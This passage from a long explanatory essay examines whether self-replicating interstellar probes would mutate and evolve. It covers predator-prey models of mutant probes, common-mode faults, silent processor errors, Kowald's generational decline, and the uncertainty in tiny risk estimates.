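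Published models of mutant probes mostly concern predators that attack other probes, which Chyba and Hand thought might stall the exploration. Predation might well be advantageous, since Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, expects taking another probe apart to be the most energy-efficient way to build a new one.

Wiley replied that the predators would first have to catch their prey. One probe can hardly chase another between the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so they can meet only in planetary systems. The original probes spread outwards at full speed and stop only to replicate, and predators have to stop for the same reason. If the original probes fill a growing disk, the predators fill a smaller disk that started later. Predators that replicated less often could advance faster, but they could overtake the original probes in only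 one direction.

Predators that arise east of the home star can't stop westbound probes before those probes reach the edge of the galaxy. But the predators can keep the original probes out of the region behind them, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow". If enough separate predators arose around the home star, their shadows would join up and confine the expansion completely. Wiley concedes that in a finite galaxy, perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey. The geometry therefore protects the original probes only while there is empty space ahead of them.

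Wiley raises two further objections to the idea that confinement explains why we see no probes. Other civilizations' probes could fill the gaps that one civilization left, and the explanation must require only a realistic number of mutations. For predators to form a ring around the home star, the same rare change must occur independently many times, and early enough. In the calculation for a galaxy with one probe per star and an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a change that needed two particular errors had at most a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring even once.

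### Prey that survive in large numbers

Forgan set aside the question of how predators arise and calculated what they would do. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. At each star, R is the number of prey probes and P the number of predators, both in thousands, and time is in millions of years. Without travel between stars, the equations are

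dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R RP

dP/dt = b_P PR − d_P P

Prey multiply at a rate b_R until they approach K, the most the star can support. Predators eat them at a rate that depends on the numbers of both. Predators multiply only by eating prey, and die at a rate d_P. Forgan then let both predators and prey move between neighbouring stars in a network of 500 stars in the part of the galaxy thought most suitable for life.

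With no limit on the prey, the two populations at a single star rise and fall in a cycle of 8.6 million years. When prey are plentiful, the predators multiply, eat most of them and then starve, which lets the prey recover. With a limit of 20,000 prey per star, the swings shrink until both populations are steady. The populations across the network also became steady when all stars had the same conditions, though this took 200 to 400 million years when probes moved between stars very slowly. When the stars had different growth rates, the total population kept oscillating.

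Forgan concluded that enough prey survive for predators to be a poor explanation of why we see no probes, but this depends heavily on his assumptions. Setting the second equation to zero gives R = d_P/b_P, which is 1,000 prey per star with his values. That is still many probes, though 95 per cent fewer than each star could support. If predators multiplied 1,000 times as readily on the same prey, the equilibrium would be one prey probe per star, and chance could easily remove it. The model also assumes that raw materials never run out and that stars don't move.

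### Mutants that replace the original probes

In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong object that Forgan's predators starve without prey. A fox can't eat grass, but a mutant probe could presumably still mine asteroids as its ancestors did. They therefore added a term for growth on raw materials, A, and another for new mutations, B. With x original probes and y mutants, their equations are

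dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The original probes grow at a rate α, lose members to predators at a rate β per predator, and turn into mutants at a rate B. Mutants replicate without predation at a rate A and die at a rate γ, and δ sets how much they gain from predation. The model assumes that A is larger than γ, so mutants can multiply without eating other probes, and that α is larger than B.

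Under these assumptions, mutants keep growing exponentially whatever happens to their prey, and the original probes decline once the number of mutants, y, exceeds (α − B)/β. The main example uses arbitrary units, with α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01, so the decline starts when y reaches about 2. The original probes die out and the mutants fill the available space. This still happens when B is zero, as long as some mutants exist at the start, so a single mutation event would be enough.

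If A is zero, the mutants depend on prey again, and the populations either cycle or settle at a balance. The paper therefore advises designers to keep foraging separate from the program that recognises other probes, so that a single mutation is less likely to produce a predator that can live only on the original design. This advice suits makers who want as many probes as possible, of whatever kind, but those who fear a runaway might prefer mutants that starve.

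The model has no geography, so every mutant can reach every original probe. In a real galaxy, Wiley's geometry would delay the replacement, because original probes on the far side of the wave would stay ahead of the mutants until they ran out of stars. Replacement could follow once the galaxy was full. Even complete replacement would be only one step of evolution, because the equations contain a single kind of mutant that never changes again.

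Neither model estimates how likely a predator is. Forgan's simulation begins with 1,000 predators and 1,800 prey at one star. In the main example of Chen, Ni and Ong, B is a hundredth of α, so the original probes produce about one predator for every 100 births. That rate is ten million times the 10⁻⁹ error rate used above for comparison, and only a small share of surviving errors would produce a predator. The models therefore describe what might follow a successful mutation, and an engineer would still have to multiply their results by the chance that such a mutation occurs.

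### The conditions for each outcome

An expansion can end in four ways, which depend on different combinations of these quantities. The examples use s = 0.01 where an advantage matters.

| Outcome | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No variant | Nμv is far below 1 | A galaxy survey with μv = 10⁻²⁰, where the expected number of variants is 10⁻⁹ |
| One contained variant | Nμv is around 1, but the variant has no advantage, dies out by chance or meets a limit that still works | The reachable universe with μv = 10⁻²⁰, where one variant is expected and has about a 2 per cent chance of establishment at constant population size |
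| One runaway variant | At least one surviving error disables every limit on copying, the line survives its first copies, and nothing outside stops it | The reachable universe with μ = 10⁻⁹ and a single 1,000-bit shut-off |
| Sustained evolution | Births in one connected population far exceed 1/(2sμv), probes compete for sites, successors inherit the changes, and further useful changes remain possible | A galaxy with replacements and μv = 10⁻⁹, if neighbours can take over one another's sites |

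A runaway could also supply the conditions for sustained evolution. If the makers planned for 10¹¹ births, a variant that turned the galaxy into 10⁴⁷ probes would exceed that number by a factor of 10³⁶. At μv = 10⁻²⁰, which is very safe for the planned survey, those births would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ successful steps. But if the runaway kept a working 256-bit check that let through only one damaged blueprint in 10⁷⁷, the expected number of successful steps would be at most 2 × 10⁻³², and the galaxy would fill with identical copies.

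## Shared faults, physical defects and mistaken estimates

A 256-bit check that works as intended accepts a randomly damaged blueprint about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. But the processor that runs the check, the program it follows and the construction of the probe can each go wrong far more often than that, so an actual probe could have a much higher μ.

### One cause behind several failures

Suppose every blueprint has to pass two checks, and each check fails with probability q = 10⁻⁶ per replication. If the failures are independent, both checks fail together with probability q², or 10⁻¹². But a power surge, or a bug in code that both checks use, could disable them at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-mode fault, and the beta-factor model is their simplest way of allowing for it. The model assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each check's failures come from a cause that disables both.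 The chance that both fail is then about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If β is 1 per cent, the first term is 10⁻⁸ and the second is about 10⁻¹². Joint failure is 10,000 times more likely than it would be with independent checks, and nearly all the risk comes from shared causes. A third check would reduce the second term to about 10⁻¹⁸, but the total would stay at 10⁻⁸ if the shared cause disabled the new check too. β would have to be 10⁻⁷¹ to reduce the first term to 10⁻⁷⁷ with these checks.

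Sandberg and Armstrong reach a similar conclusion about backups. They expect common-mode risks to outweigh the risk that every copy fails at once by chance, so beyond a certain point, adding copies no longer helps. One such risk is a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. Makers can run several of these systems independently, with a higher-level system to replace any that break, but the higher-level system can fail too.

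Correlated failures do much less harm if they affect only some of the copies than if they affect all of them. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population of M backups in which a fraction r always survive or fail together. That group protects the data no better than a single backup, so the population is as safe as 1 + (1 − r)M independent ones. For example, if half of 24 backups are in the group, the population gives the same protection as 13 independent backups.

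*AGI and Lock-In* calls independence a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger accidents, such as a meteor that hits a computer and affects every bit at once. Large accidents also tend to be noticeable and are more likely to stop a machine than to change it subtly. A bug in the checking software poses a greater risk of raising μ, because the probe keeps working and copying itself.

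### Errors that strike many probes together

Errors in different probes can also share a cause, which makes them cluster. If μ stays the same, this clustering lowers the chance that any errors occur.

Suppose μ is 10⁻¹¹ and the makers need 10¹¹ copies. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Now suppose that probes receive their blueprints in batches of 1,000, and an error always affects a whole batch. Each of the 10⁸ batches has a 10⁻¹¹ chance of error, so the chance of any error falls to 0.1 per cent, but an error that does occur affects 1,000 probes.

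A harmful variant is also less likely to disappear by chance if it starts in a cluster of probes. The line descended from a single probe with a 1 per cent advantage usually dies out, but if 1,000 probes start with the same change, at least one of their lines will almost certainly last.

A bug in the checking program that every probe carries raises each probe's μ by defeating several safeguards. It also makes the probes' errors depend on one another, because either they all have the bug or none do.

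### Processors that silently compute wrong answers

Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that Google was finding a few "mercurial" processor cores per several thousand machines. These cores had passed the factory's tests but sometimes gave wrong answers with no sign of trouble, whereas programmers usually assume that a processor either works or stops. The researchers also warned that small changes to a program can greatly change how reliably it runs on such cores.

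Engineers at Meta published a study of these errors in the same year. Meta (2025) describes a case in which a single wrong calculation led to missing rows in a data-processing application. Meta now finds silent errors in about one device per thousand, compared with one per million for bits flipped by radiation. It tests its machines during maintenance every 45 to 60 days and also runs short tests alongside normal work. A third method, which looks for suspicious patterns in software failures, outperformed the tests by 41 per cent.

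Google's later figures agree with Meta's. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests miss, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. The rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and these are minimum figures because the tests miss some bad chips. The next table shows how Google found the defective machines on one widely used platform. Each method caught machines that the methods above it had missed.

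| How Google found the fault | Share of defective machines | Per million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the machine began work | 12% | 479 |
| Tests during idle time, maintenance or repair | 29% | 1,099 |
| Investigation of suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important software | 10% | 393 |

A typical bad processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. Suppose a probe uses one processor for an hour to check its blueprint. The processor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being defective and, if it is, about an 8-in-10,000 chance of producing a wrong output in that hour, so the chance of a wrong output from a defective processor is 8 × 10⁻⁷. If one blueprint in 100 is damaged when it reaches the check, as with three dormant copies on a century-long flight, a damaged blueprint and a wrong output occur together in 8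 × 10⁻⁹ of replications, or about 800 times in a survey of the galaxy.

Most of those 800 blueprints would still fail the check. If a processor miscalculates the checksum of a damaged blueprint, the result will almost certainly still not match the stored value. The blueprint would be accepted only if there were a mistake in the final comparison or in acting on it. The number of damaged blueprints accepted could be far below 800, but these data don't support a figure like 10⁻⁷⁷.

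Three processors that vote on the result would reduce the 800 cases to about 0.002 if they failed independently. If 1 per cent of their failures had a shared cause, about 8 cases would remain. Processors of different designs from different factories would help more than additional processors of the same kind.

Repeating the check on the same processor helps in some cases. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) inserted repeated instructions into ordinary programs and compared the results. They tested over 3,000 servers that Google already suspected or knew to be faulty, and detected defects in 100. Their method found 39 per cent more defective servers than checking the same programs' final outputs did. It works because a defective processor can produce different results from the same instruction and inputs, depending on what else the chip is doing. But it cannot detect a defect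 that produces the same wrong result every time.

The faults were also hard to reproduce. Only one of the 100 servers made its errors in tests of a single instruction, while the rest made them only when running longer sequences, in some cases whole programs. A probe's self-test could easily miss a fault that appears only during real work.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, had the same difficulty with 23 faulty graphics processors at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Standard stress tests missed over 60 per cent of them. The researchers identified the faulty processors by replaying the exact computation that had gone wrong and comparing the results with those from healthy processors. Some failed in every replay, others as rarely as once in 100 million. The codes that protect memory did not detect the errors because they arose in the arithmetic.

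The two companies' findings differ on when the faults begin. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including some that cause errors only after weeks or months of use. Zheng and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the faults they studied appeared about a year after installation, and attribute these to gradual wear. Long testing before launch would remove many bad chips if Mitra and colleagues are right, but if wear is the main cause, a probe that launches with perfect processors may arrive with faulty ones. Keeping processors switched off for most of the flight would avoid wear from use, though not damage from radiation.

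### Defects that copy themselves

Checking the blueprint catches a heritable change only if the change appears there. Freitas and Merkle quote two writers who doubted that it always would. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, pointed out that a robot arm built with an error might be more likely to build other arms with the same error. Yudkowsky compared such a defect to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold without any change to DNA. A flaw that does not break a lever arm but reappears in every lever arm made with its help would pass from machine to machine even though the blueprint is unchanged.

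A defect like this counts towards μ because it is heritable and has survived every check. No number of check bits would reveal it. A physical inspection might, but not if the probe measures the new arm with a gauge that the faulty arm made. The gauge could be wrong by the same amount, which would be a common-mode fault.

In Phoenix's version, the fault would usually become rarer over time. If nine in ten of the arms that a faulty arm builds have the same fault, 12 per cent of its descendants still have it after 20 generations. A fault that helped probes replicate faster could last longer, but most defects would slow them down. Yudkowsky's version is more serious because the flaw reappears reliably. Nobody has measured how common such flaws would be in a self-replicating machine, so we have no basis for a numerical estimate.

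Makers can keep a probe from inheriting its parent's error in length by giving it a standard of length that does not come from the parent. The wavelength of light from a given kind of atom is the same at every star, so the probe can calibrate its tools against that. Other properties, such as the strength of an alloy, need separate tests.

### Kowald's probes that wear out over generations

Kowald considers a general loss of quality instead of a single defect, using a model that came from a problem in cell biology. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are partly made of proteins, so an inaccurate ribosome may build even less accurate ones. Biologists in the 1960s and 1970s worked out two possible outcomes. If accuracy is below a critical level, the errors grow with each generation until the machinery fails, an outcome they called an error catastrophe. The error rate otherwise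 settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells.

Error in the copying machinery can level off or keep growing, depending on how much of it each generation inherits. Suppose one generation's machinery has error e and the next has a + be, where a is new error and b is the share of the old error that is inherited. If a is 1 per cent and b is one half, the error rises and levels off at 2 per cent. If b is 1, each generation adds another 1 per cent until replication fails. Calibrating against an outside standard lowers b.

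Kowald's model assumes that nothing stops the decline. With the 5 per cent loss per generation in the main example, the function left after n generations is

S(n) = 0.95ⁿ

Replication stops when this falls to 0.1, which happens at n = ln 0.1 / ln 0.95, or about 44.9. The limits of 45 generations and 225 light years come from this result.

Replication also slows down long before it stops. The time to build a new probe, in years, is

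T(n) = 425 / (S(n) − 0.1)

The first generation takes 500 years, but the 44th takes about 90,000. At 1 per cent of light speed, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000 years. Without the decline, they would travel all 225 light years in 45,000 years.

The distance depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, which Kowald chose only as an illustration. The table shows how far probes would get with smaller losses if the other assumptions stay the same.

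| Function lost per generation | Generations before failure | Distance reached (light years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 |
| 1% | 229 | 1,150 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 |

Probes that lose 0.01 per cent of their function per generation could cross the whole galaxy. Makers could also accept a 5 per cent loss per generation and use fewer generations. After three generations of very large launches, probes would still have 86 per cent of their original function. Even after the 37 generations of unhindered doubling, they would have 15 per cent, just enough to keep replicating.

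Kowald's model offers little support for the claim that errors must lead to evolution. If it is right, imperfect copying ends the expansion early and keeps N small. But Kowald assumes that every line of probes declines at the same rate. If some lines declined more slowly and passed this trait on, they would travel farther and leave more descendants, so selection would favour accurate manufacturing.

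### Would makers pay for accuracy?

Kowald accepts that a probe able to replicate indefinitely is possible but argues that nobody would build one. At the speeds in the model, reaching a star 200 light years away takes 40,000 years even without any decline. Kowald guesses that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most and prefer projects that finish within their lifetimes. Distant stars also matter less to them, because they pose less of a military threat and each new system adds less to science.

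Greater accuracy slows replication because stricter inspection rejects more parts and needs more machinery, which the probe must also build. The accuracy that gives the shortest replication time is therefore below the level that would prevent an error catastrophe. Makers might choose higher accuracy to reach more stars, but Kowald thinks they would always stop short of the level needed for indefinite replication.

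The argument has several weaknesses:

- The makers may not have short lives. *AGI and Lock-In* points out that AI systems need not age. It also suggests that once a society has paid the fixed costs of making its institutions stable, making them last many times longer might be cheap.
- Lower accuracy doesn't save time for long. By Kowald's own figures, the decline adds 9,000 years to the first 100 light years, which would take only 20,000 years without it.
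- The conclusion depends on slow probes. With Tipler's faster ships and century-long construction, a line would travel 200 light years in 8,000 years.
- To explain why we see no probes, the preference has to hold for every civilization. A single exception could fill the galaxy.

Kowald anticipates the first point, saying that even a much longer lifespan would not change the basic argument. That is reasonable for makers who live 10,000 years, but not for an institution meant to last a billion years.

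### The exchange over manufacturing tolerances

In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, a July 2026 post on Centauri Dreams, the metallurgist Marinko (2026) questioned whether probes could build accurately enough at all. Marinko argued that the hardest parts to make from local material are the most precise ones, such as computer chips, sensors and bearings. NASA's 1980 study of a self-replicating factory assumed that the factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own components and would import the rest. Marinko also noted that we have almost no experience of machines older than about 50 years, and that a probe's repair equipment ages along with everything else.

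Readers replied that life replicates well without any of this. Marinko (2026) answered in a second post, *What the Comments Taught Me*, that cells never have to build bearings accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. Life tolerates many errors and discards most of its offspring, but a probe must build a particular machine "to specified tolerances". If the probe's makers relaxed that requirement enough for a biological strategy to work, they would have "seeded a biosphere" and could not predict what it would become.

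A reader named Randy Chung objected that machines can build machines more accurate than themselves. People started with stones and bones and progressed to steel machine tools and watch gears, and a probe could build a crude workshop first and improve it in stages. If Chung is right, copies need not be worse than their parents, so the steady decline Kowald described is not inevitable. Marinko did not deny that tools can be improved this way, but replied that people had a whole planet's ores, water and air to draw on. Even a factory that can make 99 per cent of itself stops when it runs out of the parts it can't make.

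Marinko's reply is more about missing parts than accuracy, but missing parts would also limit evolution. If each probe needs chips from home, the stock of chips sets an upper limit on N, even for a runaway that has lost every other restraint. The chips would also not get worse with each generation, because the probes would not make them. But if they all came from the same factory, they could all have the same hidden defect.

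### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a careful calculation of μ may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is not. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

The vertical bar means "given that". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. This is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

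The same reasoning applies to probes. Suppose the makers calculate that μ is 10⁻⁷⁷, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they have overlooked a flaw that makes it 10⁻⁹. With that flaw, a survey of the galaxy would produce about 100 surviving errors, so at least one would be practically certain. The overall risk of a surviving error is therefore about one in 1,000, and it would be the same if the calculated rate were 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

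Putting the average error rate into the usual formula would overstate the risk. The average is 0.001 × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻¹², which would imply a risk of nearly 10 per cent if the 10¹¹ copies were independent. But either all the copies have the flaw or none do, so the errors occur only in the one case in 1,000 where the flaw exists.

The next table keeps the one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and varies how bad the flaw is.

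| μ if the flaw exists | Risk in a galaxy survey (N = 10¹¹) | Risk in the reachable universe (N = 10²⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Once the calculated rate is far below these figures, makers gain little by lowering it further. They gain more by limiting how much a single mistake can raise μ, or by making mistakes less likely.

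The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, but Ord and colleagues give reasons to think it is not too high. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which found flaws in about 11 per cent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. In software, a bug in a common search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

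Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. For probes, the theory of error-correcting codes is solid, and others can recheck the arithmetic. The model is the weakest part, because it determines which dangers the calculation includes. Ellery and Eiben's estimate for machines on the Moon, for example, left out the length of the blueprint. A model might also leave out defects that bypass the blueprint, or changes that error correction does not prevent because an intelligent probe makes them deliberately.

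According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a similarly tiny estimate at an Oxford conference, putting the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimate that small is a poor guide to the actual risk, because the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong is far greater. This does not mean that the collider was dangerous, since a disaster might be very unlikely even if the reasoning were flawed.

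Ord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than calculated. They agree that this is possible in general, but when a calculated risk is close to zero, almost any correction raises it. The second is that the problem is hopeless because no argument is ever certain. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt. Suppose two teams each design a safeguard, and each safeguard has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both safeguards have one is one in a million. If a tenth of such flaws come from a belief that both teams share, the chance is about one in 10,000.

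This uncertainty does not show that evolution is guaranteed. A one-in-1,000 chance of a surviving error is far from certainty, and the error must still produce a viable variant. Ord and colleagues add that doubt about an argument lowers probability estimates that are very close to 1. Someone who calculates that mutation is 99.9999 per cent certain should allow for having misjudged N or μ.

### How much testing can prove

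Makers could try to measure μ instead of calculating it. The 3/n rule for simulated blueprints applies here too, so to be 95 per cent confident that μ is below 10⁻¹¹, they would need about 3 × 10¹¹ error-free copies. If each test meant building a whole probe, that would be three times as many probes as a survey of the galaxy requires.

Copying only the blueprint takes far fewer resources. At 10 gigabytes per second, 10,000 computers could make 3 × 10¹¹ copies of a 1.5-gigabyte blueprint in about seven weeks. But limiting the risk for the whole galaxy to one in a million requires a μ of 10⁻¹⁷, and the same computers would take over 140,000 years to demonstrate that.

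The test would also cover only the parts and conditions it reproduced. Processors tested when new on Earth may behave differently after a century of radiation, and a test of copying would not detect a faulty robot arm. Testing can even hide a fault. Zheng and colleagues found that two faulty graphics processors failed less often when detailed monitoring was added, apparently because it changed the timing of their work.

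Makers can save time by testing each safeguard separately. In one test, they might deliberately damage every blueprint to see how many get past a check. In another, they might measure how often damage occurs naturally. Multiplying the two results gives a much lower error rate than either test could demonstrate alone, but only if the failures are independent.

Testing that independence takes as many replications as the shortcut saves. Suppose again that two checks each fail once in a million replications. To show that less than a millionth of the failures are shared, testers would have to see one check fail about 3 million times without the other failing at the same time. That would take 3 × 10¹² replications, as many as it takes to show directly that the two checks fail together less than once in 10¹² replications. Testers could speed this up by causing failures deliberately, but they would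 then test only the causes they had thought of.
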